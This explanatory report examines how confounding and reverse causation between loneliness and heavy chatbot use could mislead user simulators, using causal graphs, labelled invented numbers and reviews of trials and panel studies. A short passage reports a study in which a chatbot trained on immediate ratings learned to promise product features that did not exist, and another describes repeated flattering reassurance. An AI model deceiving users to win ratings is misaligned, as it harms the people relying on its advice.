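# Confounding between loneliness and heavy chatbot use in what user simulators learn

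## Why the link between loneliness and chatbot use can mislead a user simulator

A user simulator is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, or reports how that human would fare afterwards. It produces the user's side of the exchange, including questions, follow-ups, complaints and when the user gives up and leaves. Many developers make one by telling an ordinary assistant model to act as a user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned a model on records of real conversations, which makes theirs a log-trained simulator. Either way, the developer usually steers the simulator with a persona, which is a description of the user in its prompt. For example, the persona might be a nineteen-year-old student who has just moved to a city where she knows nobody.

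The appeal of user simulators is mostly practical. Trials with live users cost too much and expose real people to unvetted assistants, the usual reasons given in *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026). Simulators are now also used to train assistants. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes using simulated users' inferred satisfaction as the assistant's training reward.

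Mental health is an obvious use for user simulators. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tests chatbots over many turns with simulated users who have psychiatric vulnerabilities, to find behavior that seems kind in any one reply but does harm as it accumulates. *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization* (2025) reports a strong correlation between its best simulator's results and the performance of real models. That is encouraging, but a simulator could rank chatbots correctly on how their conversations go and still be wrong about how those conversations affect people a month later.

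Loneliness is a delayed outcome, measured weeks or months after the conversations, and the usual way of training assistants does not take it into account. Raters or users compare replies on the spot, and training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that these quick judgments miss effects that build up over months. Diary studies and panels that follow the same people over time could catch such effects, but they are hard to run at scale. Their results also tend to arrive after developers have finished the model, and they are hard to attribute to any particular model behaviour because much else happens to a person in the meantime.

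Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same difficulty as one of credit assignment. Feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the outcome gets further away, and training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. They propose, among other remedies, a model that predicts how a conversation will eventually turn out from an early part of it, so that the prediction can serve as a reward in place of the missing outcome. A user simulator that could predict how lonely a person will be in four weeks would serve this purpose very well, so a developer might use one to make that prediction.

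*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for shopping. A language model plays a customer who takes a chatbot's advice, buys something and then finds out whether it met the need. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose but the real value of their purchases fell, because the chatbot learned to promise features that the products lacked. When feedback came after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and real value both rose. Liang and colleagues add that mistakes in the simulated outcomes give the chatbot no incentive to deceive, because nothing it tells the customer can change them.

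That reassurance covers less when the outcome is loneliness. A product table can list whether a television has 8K resolution, but no table lists how a month of warm replies affects a lonely person. A simulator has to learn that relation from somewhere, and the most readily available evidence is about people who used chatbots as they chose. If that evidence is misleading, the assistant will learn to be colder or warmer for a bad reason, even if it never deceives anyone.

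### One correlation, several causes

MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier* summarises two studies by the laboratory and OpenAI in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT were the loneliest. According to the article, nobody can tell from this whether the chatbot causes the loneliness or lonely people seek out emotional bonds with it, although the headline suggests the first explanation.

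The second possibility is selection into use, meaning that lonely people choose to use chatbots more often than others do. They may approach AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner, as safe, uncritical and always available substitutes for human company, according to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a sample of chatbot users with a loneliness figure of 90%, markedly higher than in comparable student populations. A gap that large might reflect harm, but it could also appear if companions had no effect on loneliness and merely attracted lonely people.

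Reverse causation is a problem similar to confounding, in which the supposed outcome drives the supposed treatment during the study. For example, a man whose relationship ends in the second week of a four-week study might grow lonelier, talk to the chatbot more as a result, and score as both a heavy user and a lonely one at the end. A questionnaire from the first day would show nothing unusual, so knowing how lonely people were at the start does not remove the problem.

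Chatbot use may also increase or reduce loneliness. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes a loop from earlier research on AI companions, in which people turned to them out of loneliness and continued use could then deepen their disconnection from the people around them. If that is right, loneliness and use can each lead to the other in the same person.

Survey researchers have to assume a causal direction. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, surveyed 843 people aged 18 to 29 who had recently used a companion chatbot, and treated use as a possible cause of loneliness because it might displace time with others offline. *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students* puts loneliness before use, as the link between depression and turning to a chatbot. Both directions are plausible.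 Researchers cannot tell which is right from a questionnaire that people fill in once, as Xiao's respondents did, because the same correlation would fit either.

A causal graph makes the trouble easier to see. It has a dot for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, and three dots are enough here:

- *Baseline loneliness*, meaning how lonely a person was before the treatment began, has one arrow to the treatment, since lonely people seek it out more often.
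- Baseline loneliness has another arrow to *later loneliness*, since people who are lonely in March tend to be lonely in April.
- Between the *treatment* and later loneliness there may or may not be an arrow. This is the one the developer wants to know about.

Even if that last arrow is missing, the treatment and later loneliness will still be correlated, because baseline loneliness affects both. Statisticians call the route from the treatment back to the shared cause and then to the outcome a backdoor path. It produces confounding, which means that the shared cause distorts the comparison between people who got the treatment and people who did not. A randomised trial prevents this by assigning the treatment by chance, as with a coin toss. Baseline loneliness then can't influence who gets the treatment, so the arrow into the treatment disappears, and so does the backdoor path.

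If A is the treatment and Y is the outcome, P(Y | A) is the probability of the outcome among people who happened to receive the treatment. P(Y | do(A)), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the probability of the outcome if somebody gave everyone the treatment. Comparing P(Y | A) across treatments gives the *observed difference*, while comparing P(Y | do(A)) gives the *causal effect*, which is the gap in outcomes if the same people were given one treatment or the other.

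Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, make the same distinction using potential outcomes. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) under the treatment and Y(0) without it, and the average causal effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0). Since a real person experiences only one of the two, researchers have to compare similar groups of people. In a simulator, a developer can run the same persona through both versions, but it is unclear whether this avoids the problem. Lin and colleagues think that by default it does not.

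### Five treatments under one name

So far this report has called the treatment "use", as most headlines do. The word covers at least five different things, and evidence about one can be almost no help in understanding another.

*Access* is whether a person can use a chatbot at all. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment on access in which some participants gave up AI for a time and others kept using it. The effect of access always depends on what takes the chatbot's place, so we can't say whether a chatbot reduces loneliness without naming the alternative. The Indian Express' *Can AI fix loneliness?* describes a trial at the University of British Columbia in which 300 first-semester students spent 14 days texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot, or writing a sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness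 fell by nine per cent among those who texted a student and by two per cent among both those who used the chatbot and those who kept a journal.

People with the same access to a chatbot may use it for five minutes or five hours a day. "Heavy user" can mean someone who spends a lot of time on it each day or someone who has had an account for a long time, and the deactivation experiment found different results for the two. Giving up AI reduced loneliness about equally for people who had spent much or little time on it each day, but reduced it more for those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. The experiment didn't assign people their daily hours or the age of their accounts, so these results show for whom stopping had a larger effect, but not what an extra hour a day would do.

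People also choose which chatbot to use, and someone who wants company will probably choose a different one from someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) covers Stanford research on more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service on which people design and talk to characters. Among users with few people around them offline, intense use was associated with poor well-being. This is a correlation within one product, but the headline suggests an effect of companions in general. To learn how Character.AI's effects differ from those of a general assistant, researchers would have to give similar people one or the other.

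The two remaining treatments are the ones a developer controls directly. The assistant's *general manner* is how it behaves across weeks of conversation, including how warm it is, how readily it agrees, and how much it acts like a friend. A *single reply* is one message. The effect of a manner may not equal the sum of the effects of single replies, as an example from Anderson and colleagues shows. A user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals, and the assistant keeps answering that the other person is probably just busy. Each answer is fine on its own, but over weeks they can delay an honest look at the situation. Rating the replies one at a time would not detect that harm.

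Training with user simulators usually scores replies or conversations, while most of the evidence on loneliness concerns hours of use or access to a chatbot. A correlation between hours and loneliness is not evidence about the effects of warm replies. In ordinary records, however, these aspects of chatbot use are likely to move together. Lonely users are more likely to have long sessions, use companion apps and receive affectionate replies, partly because assistants respond to what people write and a sad message tends to draw a gentle answer. A language model may therefore treat a gentle answer in a transcript as evidence that the user is lonely. Lin and colleagues use the term "user drift" for the resulting problem, in which a simulated user's unstated traits change with the treatment.

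### A worked example with invented numbers

All the figures below are invented and simple enough to check by hand. They describe an assistant whose manner is either warm or plain.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 300 are lonely at the start and 700 are not. A chatbot gives warm replies to 80% of the lonely users and 20% of the others, and plain replies to the rest. A month later, 70% of the users who began lonely are lonely, as are 10% of the others. The example assumes that warm replies have no causal effect on anyone's loneliness.

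| | Got warm replies | Of these, lonely later | Got plain replies | Of these, lonely later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely at the start (300) | 240 | 168 | 60 | 42 |
| Not lonely at the start (700) | 140 | 14 | 560 | 56 |
| All users (1,000) | 380 | 182 (47.9%) | 620 | 98 (15.8%) |

In the bottom row, later loneliness is 47.9% after warm replies and 15.8% after plain ones. The whole 32-point gap comes from who is in each column. Of the people who got warm replies, 63% were lonely to begin with, against just under 10% of those who got plain ones. Anyone who looks only at the bottom row would miss this difference, and warmth would seem to triple the risk.

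Suppose the only change is that warm replies now lower everyone's risk of later loneliness by 5 percentage points, from 70% to 65% for users who began lonely and from 10% to 5% for the rest. The column for warm replies then has 163 people who are lonely later (156 who began lonely and 7 who did not), or 42.9%, while the column for plain replies stays at 15.8%. Warm replies still look seriously harmful, even though they lower every user's risk.

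The comparison would still mislead if the benefit were larger. The largest equal reduction the example allows is 10 points, which would eliminate later loneliness among users who were not lonely at the start. Even then, 37.9% of users would be lonely after warm replies and 15.8% after plain ones. Collecting data from more users would not help either. With a million users in the same proportions, the percentages would be identical, and an analyst would only be more confident in the wrong conclusion.

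What does help is to compare like with like. Among users who began lonely, 65% are lonely later after warm replies and 70% after plain ones. Among the others the figures are 5% and 10%. The benefit of 5 points is plain to see in both groups. To get one figure for the whole population, average the two groups by their real sizes, 30% and 70%:

- If everyone got warm replies: 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 5% = 23%
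- If everyone got plain replies: 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 10% = 28%

The true effect is back, with the right sign and the right size. In symbols, with L for baseline loneliness and the sum running over lonely and not lonely, the two calculations for warm replies are:

- P(Y | A = warm) = Σ P(Y | A = warm, L) × P(L | A = warm) = 42.9%
- P(Y | do(A = warm)) = Σ P(Y | A = warm, L) × P(L) = 23%

The observed and causal figures use the same risks for the two groups and differ only in how they weight them. The observed figure weights each group by its share of the people who got warm replies, and the causal figure by its share of all users.

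The repair works this well because baseline loneliness is the only thing that influences both the replies and the outcome, and it was measured. The records also include 60 lonely users who got plain replies and can be compared with those who got warm ones. If every lonely user had got warm replies, the records would hold no evidence of how lonely users fare with plain ones. Real records rarely meet all these conditions. Depression, a small circle of friends or a recent move could each affect both how people use a chatbot and how lonely they are later, and any such factor that goes unmeasured leaves a backdoor path open.

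Training a language model to predict what comes next in such records does not particularly encourage it to do the averaging. If the only information about a user is that the replies were warm, 42.9% is the correct forecast, and a better-trained model would come closer to it. Adding "lonely" to the persona should help, since the relevant figures are then 65% and 70%, but a persona is a few lines long and omits most of what is true of a person. The error occurs when a developer uses the forecasts to decide how warm an assistant should be, compares 42.9% with 15.8%, and removes warmth that was helping users.

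When a developer asks a simulator what would happen if the reply were warm, it could return either something like 42.9%, which describes the people who tend to get warm replies, or something like 23%, which describes what would happen if everyone got them.

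## What the four-week ChatGPT trial found for assigned and for self-chosen use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The trial randomly assigned how each participant would talk to ChatGPT but let them choose for how long, so it produced results on both assigned and self-chosen use from the same people. They exchanged over 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The participants were about 40 years old on average, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot, so the results are mostly about ordinary adults using a general assistant.

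Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes with three types of conversation. The modes were:

- *Text*, with ChatGPT's default behaviour.
- *Neutral voice*, with instructions that made ChatGPT more professional.
- *Engaging voice*, with instructions that made it more responsive and expressive, both in how it sounded and in what it said.

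Some participants could talk about anything they liked. Others were given a new topic each day, either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or non-personal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The comparison between the two voice modes is the trial's closest test of the assistant's general manner. Differences between text and voice are harder to interpret because the voice modes also ran on different instructions.

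The trial measured four outcomes. Participants rated their loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and how much they socialised with other people on a scale from 0 to 5. They also answered questions about emotional dependence, such as distress at being separated from the chatbot, and about problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. Average loneliness at the start was 2.22, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

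Participants spent an average of 5.32 minutes a day with ChatGPT, barely more than the instructions required. Individual averages ranged from about 1 minute to almost 28. A "heavy user" in this trial talked to ChatGPT for perhaps 15 or 20 minutes a day, which many people would consider light use.

### The first version's estimates

Fang and colleagues released the first version of the paper in March 2025. They used a regression to predict each outcome at week four from the mode, the type of conversation and the daily minutes, while controlling for the participant's starting score, age and gender. These are the coefficients they discuss, with positive numbers meaning higher scores:

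| | Loneliness | Socialising | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with open-ended | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More minutes a day | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The top three rows show what Fang and colleagues assigned, and the bottom row shows what participants chose. Loneliness differed very little between the assigned conditions. A difference of 0.04 is about a twentieth of the baseline standard deviation, and the two voices hardly differ from each other.

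The first version also reported that the effects of the conditions depended on how long people used the chatbot. The advantages of voice disappeared with longer daily use, and longer use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than longer use of text. Longer use was associated with more emotional dependence in conversations on non-personal topics than in open-ended ones, but with a smaller drop in socialising.

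### What changed in the revision

The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions, although people and ChatGPT talked differently in different conditions. The revision dropped all the earlier claims about the conditions, including the abstract's claims of apparent benefits from voice, slightly more loneliness from personal topics, and greater dependence among heavy users with non-personal topics.

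The finding about time spent with the chatbot became the main result in the revision. In the first version, higher daily use "correlated with" worse outcomes. In the revision, people who "voluntarily used the chatbot more" had consistently worse outcomes, whatever condition they were assigned to. The findings about personality also changed. The first abstract linked emotional attachment tendencies to loneliness and trust in the chatbot to dependence, while the revised one links trust and social attraction towards the chatbot to dependence and problematic use. The revised title drops "randomized" and adds "extended", but the abstract still describes a randomised experiment with the same 981 people.

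The revised abstract doesn't explain the change, but the first version's tables suggest a reason. The regression behind the significant results had 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which is the number of rows of data minus the number of coefficients. The model as described has nine coefficients: an intercept, one for the starting score, two for mode, two for type of conversation, and one each for age, gender and minutes. That implies 4,905 rows, exactly five for each of the 981 participants, so the regression seems to have counted each participant as five separate people.

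Counting each person five times makes the results look more certain than they are. If the rows were plain copies, the standard errors would be too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Correcting for this would raise the p-value for neutral voice and loneliness from 0.005 to about 0.2, where the p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if voice had no effect. A mixed model in the first version, a type of regression that allows for repeated measurements of the same person, showed no significant effect of any condition. All this is a reconstruction from the published numbers, and Fang and colleagues may have had other reasons for the change.

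### Why the minutes were not randomised

Randomisation prevents confounding only in the comparison between conditions. Everyone was told to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and each person decided whether to continue beyond that. That decision probably depended on how much free time and company the person had, which also affects how lonely someone is a month later. The comparison between people who talked for longer and those who talked for less time is therefore observational, even within a randomised trial. In the causal graph, randomisation removed the arrows into the condition but not those into minutes of use, so the backdoor path between minutes and loneliness remains.

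Fang and colleagues rightly controlled for starting loneliness, which removes much of the confounding. That starting score had a coefficient of 0.88, so people who began the trial lonely mostly ended it lonely. But controlling for it isn't enough, for several reasons.

Two people who start with the same loneliness score can change differently over the four weeks. One might have just moved to a new city and be about to make friends, while the other has slowly been losing touch with theirs. Both score 2.2 on the first day, but the second might talk to ChatGPT for longer and would be lonelier at week four with or without it. Reverse causation also remains possible, as in the earlier example of the break-up in the second week.

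Another reason is that the score comes from eight questions answered on one day, so it measures loneliness with some error. Suppose, in an invented example, that nobody's true loneliness changes during the month and that ChatGPT has no effect on it. Suppose also that the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that four-fifths of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, and that true loneliness has a correlation of 0.3 with daily minutes. The correlation between minutes and the final score would then be about 0.27. After controlling for the starting score, the regression would still give minutes a standardized coefficient of about 0.06. With 981 people, that would usually be statistically significant, even though ChatGPT use had no effect on loneliness.

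Participants first answered the questions about emotional dependence and problematic use after a week of talking to ChatGPT, so their starting scores may already include some of its effect. Controlling for those scores could hide part of that effect.

Controlling for minutes of use can also bias the comparison between conditions. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, so the condition influenced how long people talked. The first version's regression controlled for minutes, so it compared text and voice users who talked for equally long. Someone who talks for six minutes a day is fairly typical with the engaging voice but unusually keen with text. If keen users tend to get lonelier for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, the text users in that comparison will end up lonelier, and voice will seem to help even if it has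 no effect. The first version's results point in this direction. To keep the benefit of randomisation, researchers have to compare everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they talked.

The differences between modes provide some evidence about the effect of talking longer that doesn't depend on who chose to talk more. Some people were randomly assigned a mode that led them to talk for almost two minutes longer each day. If extra minutes were very harmful, those people should have ended up worse off, but the revision detected no such difference. This evidence is weak, because two minutes is a small change and the voice could have had benefits that cancelled out the harm. It is still better evidence than the correlation with chosen minutes.

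### Nobody went without ChatGPT

Participants in all nine conditions used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. Even the text and open-ended conversation conditions, which Fang and colleagues call "control" conditions, involved ordinary ChatGPT use. The first version of the paper reported that participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since they had no comparison group without a chatbot.

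The revised result supports only the claim that these modes and topics made no detectable difference over four weeks of about five minutes' use a day. People who used a chatbot for two hours a day might respond differently to its manner. The nine conditions would also have looked alike if ChatGPT had made everyone lonelier by the same amount. To measure the effect of use itself, researchers need a control group that doesn't use a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had such a group and found no significant overall effect on loneliness.

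### Forty million conversations and some headlines

OpenAI published a companion study, which Fortune (2025) describes as an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. OpenAI also surveyed over 4,000 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. According to MIT Media Lab, the study correlated users' reported feelings towards ChatGPT with features of their conversations.

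A study like this can show how common emotional conversations are and which kinds of users have them. For example, Fortune reports that "power users" were the most likely to think of ChatGPT as a friend, which would be hard to learn from 981 people on an assigned daily task. But OpenAI didn't assign how people used ChatGPT in this part of the research, so the study can't show whether long conversations lead people to see ChatGPT as a friend or whether people who see it that way have longer conversations. Following heavy users for three months shows how their use develops, but not how they would have fared if they had used it less.

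Some headlines were less careful. MIT Media Lab's *Study finds extensive AI chatbot use can deepen feelings of loneliness* introduces a radio interview with Cathy Fang, the trial's lead author. "Can deepen" implies that the time participants chose to spend with the chatbot increased their loneliness, although the article reports Fang's view that the answer so far is complicated. The subtitle of *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a newsletter item about the same two studies, makes the opposite claim, that ChatGPT may ease loneliness. That claim probably comes from the small average fall in loneliness over the four weeks, though the item itself mentions that there was no group without ChatGPT.

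Both headlines could cite the same trial because one relied on the difference between people who used ChatGPT for more and less time, and the other on the change over time. Neither comparison was randomized. Even after the revision, 404 Media quoted the first version's abstract in an article about the trial in which students texted strangers. Language models train on articles like these, so a simulator might learn the causal claim without seeing any of the trial's data.

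### What a simulator would learn from the trial

A simulator could be fine-tuned on the trial's records, including each participant's condition, daily minutes and final loneliness. From the conditions, it would learn that switching someone from text to an engaging voice makes little or no difference to their loneliness. Because participants were assigned to conditions at random, the simulator would be learning about P(Y | do(A)), but only for people like the participants who use ChatGPT for about as long as they did. If it were trained on the conclusions of the paper's first version instead, it would learn that voice reduces loneliness, which the revised version doesn't support.

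The simulator would learn from the minutes of use that people who talk for longer end up lonelier. This would help the developer predict which users are likely to be lonely next month, because somebody who talks to ChatGPT for 25 minutes a day is probably at higher risk. It's much less useful for deciding whether to end every conversation after five minutes. The simulator would probably forecast that this limit reduces loneliness, because the people in its records who stopped at five minutes were less lonely. But the limit would apply to people who wanted to talk for 25 minutes, and it wouldn't give them the free time, friends or plans of the people who stopped at five.

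If the developer asked what would happen without ChatGPT, the simulator would have even less evidence, because everyone in the records used it. It could most simply extend the pattern from 25 and five minutes of use down to zero, and forecast that people would be least lonely with no chatbot.

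## Year-long studies of who becomes lonelier and who turns to chatbots

In the four-week trial, people who chose to talk to ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, but their use and their loneliness built up over the same month, so either could have come first. Researchers can separate the two in time by surveying the same people repeatedly over a year. Loneliness could lead to chatbot use, use could lead to loneliness, or both. In the first case, people who are lonely in January should use chatbots more in May than less lonely people who used them equally in January. In the second, heavy users in January should be lonelier in May than lighter users who were equally lonely in January.

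The usual test is a *cross-lagged panel model*, which is a pair of regressions. With L for loneliness, U for chatbot use and t for the survey, they are:

- L(t) = a × L(t−1) + b × U(t−1) + error
- U(t) = c × U(t−1) + d × L(t−1) + error

The coefficients a and c measure how much people stay the same over time. The coefficient b measures the extra later loneliness associated with earlier chatbot use among people who were equally lonely at the start, and d measures the extra later use associated with earlier loneliness among people who used chatbots equally at the start.

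A positive b is weaker evidence of an effect than it looks, because some people are lonelier than others for years and also use chatbots more. As in the four-week trial, controlling for one earlier score removes only part of that difference. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the variation in each score comes from lasting differences between people and the rest from unrelated ups and downs. If lasting loneliness and lasting use have a correlation of 0.3, and neither affects the other, the model would still give b and d values of about 0.07 each. An analyst might then wrongly conclude that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other.

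Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each person with themselves. A *random-intercept* version of the model estimates each person's average across the surveys and uses only the differences from that average. For example, researchers could test whether a woman who used chatbots more than usual for her in the spring was lonelier than usual for her in the autumn. This removes the effects of anything that stays fixed during the year, such as her temperament and upbringing, but anything that changes during the year can still distort the comparison. The method needs at least three surveys. It also measures change within a person, which a developer needs to know about before altering how an assistant behaves.

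### Four surveys in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, gives the details. Half of the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. They were asked to complete four surveys, four months apart; 979 completed all four and 466 completed three. The remaining third or so completed only one or two, so their answers provide little information about change.

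Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. These purposes included regular social conversations, companionship and advice on life decisions, so somebody who asked ChatGPT whether to take a job in another city would count. Between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use at each survey, and the average frequency didn't change significantly over the year.

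The surveys measured loneliness in two ways. A single question asked how emotionally isolated participants had felt from other people, and a broader measure covered their overall sense of social connection. The results were:

| | Emotional isolation | Social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Did feeling worse predict more chatbot use four months later? | Yes | Yes |
| Did more chatbot use predict feeling worse four months later? | Yes | No significant link |

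The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, because only the first effect held on both measures. This study supports both selection into use and reverse causation, which are the problems a developer should worry about most when reading a simulator's forecasts.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the two measures gave different results for the effect of use because feelings of isolation shift fairly easily, while social connection is closer to a stable self-image that a few months of chatting wouldn't reshape. This is plausible, but the broader measure could still change. According to Hedrih, participants who went through a break-up tended to feel less connected four months later. If chatbots reduce social connection, the effect is probably smaller than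 that of a break-up.

Measurement error could also explain the disagreement. A single question gives a noisier score than a broad scale, so controlling for that score removes less of the lasting difference between people. The remaining difference would produce a link between chatbot use and later isolation even if use had no effect, and the link would be weaker on the broad scale.

The two results may also be compatible. One estimate can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meant more to find patterns than to test a prediction fixed in advance. Their summary also says that "increased" use predicted "increased" loneliness, which sounds like change within a person, but researchers often describe the ordinary cross-lagged model in the same words.

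The finding about isolation is compatible with studies in which people feel better right after talking to a chatbot. Dunn, who has run some of those studies, argues that the immediate feeling is easier to test than the consequences months later.

### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied heavier and more social use. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured well-being by averaging responses to six statements, only one of which was about feeling lonely. The others covered life satisfaction, good and bad moods, belonging and support from other people.

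They measured three aspects of how people engaged with chatbots. *Interaction intensity* combined daily time spent with chatbots and answers to questions such as whether chatbots had become part of a person's routine. *Companionship use* was how much people treated chatbots as companions, judged from their own ratings or their descriptions of the relationship. *Self-disclosure* was how comfortable they felt sharing personal things.

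These are the standardised coefficients, in which −0.03 means that well-being was 0.03 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of extra engagement:

| | Direct link from early engagement to later well-being | Indirect link through continued engagement | Link from later engagement through in-person contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.03 | −0.02 |
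| Companionship use, from descriptions | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues estimated the indirect link between intense use at the start and well-being a year later by multiplying two coefficients. More intense use at the start predicted more intense use a year later (0.42), which was associated with lower well-being at that time (−0.08). The product is about −0.03. The same calculation for people's own ratings of companionship use gave −0.01, which wasn't significant. By comparison, well-being at the start predicted well-being a year later with a coefficient of about 0.75.

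The 0.42 links the first survey to the second, but the −0.08 links use and well-being in the same questionnaire. The −0.08 controls for how people were doing a year earlier, but it can't show whether use or well-being changed first. People whose well-being fell in the tenth month and who then turned to Character.AI could produce the same −0.08 as people who were harmed by it.

Adding the direct and indirect links from early intensity makes the order of events clearer and gives a total of about −0.06. But the 95% confidence interval for the direct link alone runs from −0.13 to 0.06, so the total could reflect a modest harm or no effect.

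The same problem is more serious for the link through in-person contact. Zhang and colleagues propose that time with chatbots displaces time with people, which then lowers well-being. They asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so all three links in that chain come from answers given on the same day. Suppose a man's closest friend moves away. He sees fewer people, feels worse and starts using Character.AI in the evenings. His answers would look like displacement, although the chatbot didn't reduce his time with anyone. The regression linking chatbot use to in-person contact also doesn't control for earlier well-being or earlier contact, so people who were already unhappy and isolated when the study began could account for some of the association.

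Zhang and colleagues also conclude that reduced contact "mainly explained" the links between engagement and well-being, but its role appears smaller in their coefficients. Adding contact to the model shrinks the link between later intensity and well-being from −0.08 to −0.06, so contact accounts for little more than a quarter of it. The remaining link is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.074), but among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the link was −0.11 and clearly significant even with contact in the model.

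The analysis also covers only half of the cross-lagged design, using early engagement to predict later well-being but not the reverse. It therefore can't test for the pattern Folk and Dunn found on both of their measures, in which loneliness came before chatbot use.

As with the dependence scores in the four-week trial, the first survey wasn't a true baseline. Every participant had already used Character.AI for more than a month, and half had used it for more than a year, so the study left out people who tried it and quickly quit.

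### Who came back for the second survey

Almost 63% of the participants didn't return. Most of them had stopped being active on Prolific, the website where Zhang and colleagues recruited them, but the people who left differed from those who stayed. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation of extra intensity of use at the start, and about 27% lower for each standard deviation of extra well-being. The study therefore lost many of its contented heavy users, who might have been the best evidence that heavy use can be harmless.

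A difference at the start causes little bias if the analysis controls for it, as this one partly does. Changes in people's lives before they dropped out matter more. If heavy users who were doing well got busy and stopped taking surveys, the remaining participants would show a link between use and low well-being that didn't exist in the whole group. If people in crisis stopped answering, the study would miss real harm. The remaining participants' answers can't show which of these happened.

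Zhang and colleagues try to correct for dropout with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adds a term based on it to the other regressions. The correction is most convincing when some variable affects who returns but is otherwise unrelated to how they are doing. The best candidate here is the number of tasks people had previously completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted returning. But a person who spends hours every day on paid online surveys may also see fewer people, which would make the correction unreliable.

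Dropout also makes the simple averages misleading. Average life satisfaction among Character.AI users was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second figure covers only the people who returned, and they tended to have lower well-being to begin with.

### What people wrote on Reddit before and after Replika

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts, which are much closer than surveys to the text that language models learn from. They found 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" in a forum about Replika, a popular AI companion, and collected all their Reddit posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They built three comparison groups from people who posted about assistants such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about no AI assistant.

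Yuan and colleagues compared Replika users with people who had similar *propensity scores*. A propensity score here is the estimated probability that someone with a given posting history belongs to the Replika group. It was based on how often people posted, their use of 500 common words, the psychological categories of those words, and how many of their posts a classifier had labelled as lonely, depressed, anxious, stressed or suicidal. This left 1,984 Replika users and between about 5,600 and 6,800 people in each comparison group. The largest remaining difference between groups on any of these features was 0.23 standard deviations, just under the study's limit of 0.25, though many researchers prefer a limit of 0.1.

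They also used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. If lonely posts rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and stayed at 2% among the others, the result would be one percentage point. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, as long as both would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

| Replika users compared with people who posted about | Lonely posts, matched comparison | Lonely posts, difference-in-differences | Suicidal posts, matched comparison | Suicidal posts, difference-in-differences |
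|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | +91% | +0.58 points | +52% | +1.39 points |
| Alexa or Google Assistant | +106% | +0.58 points | +28% | +0.95 points |
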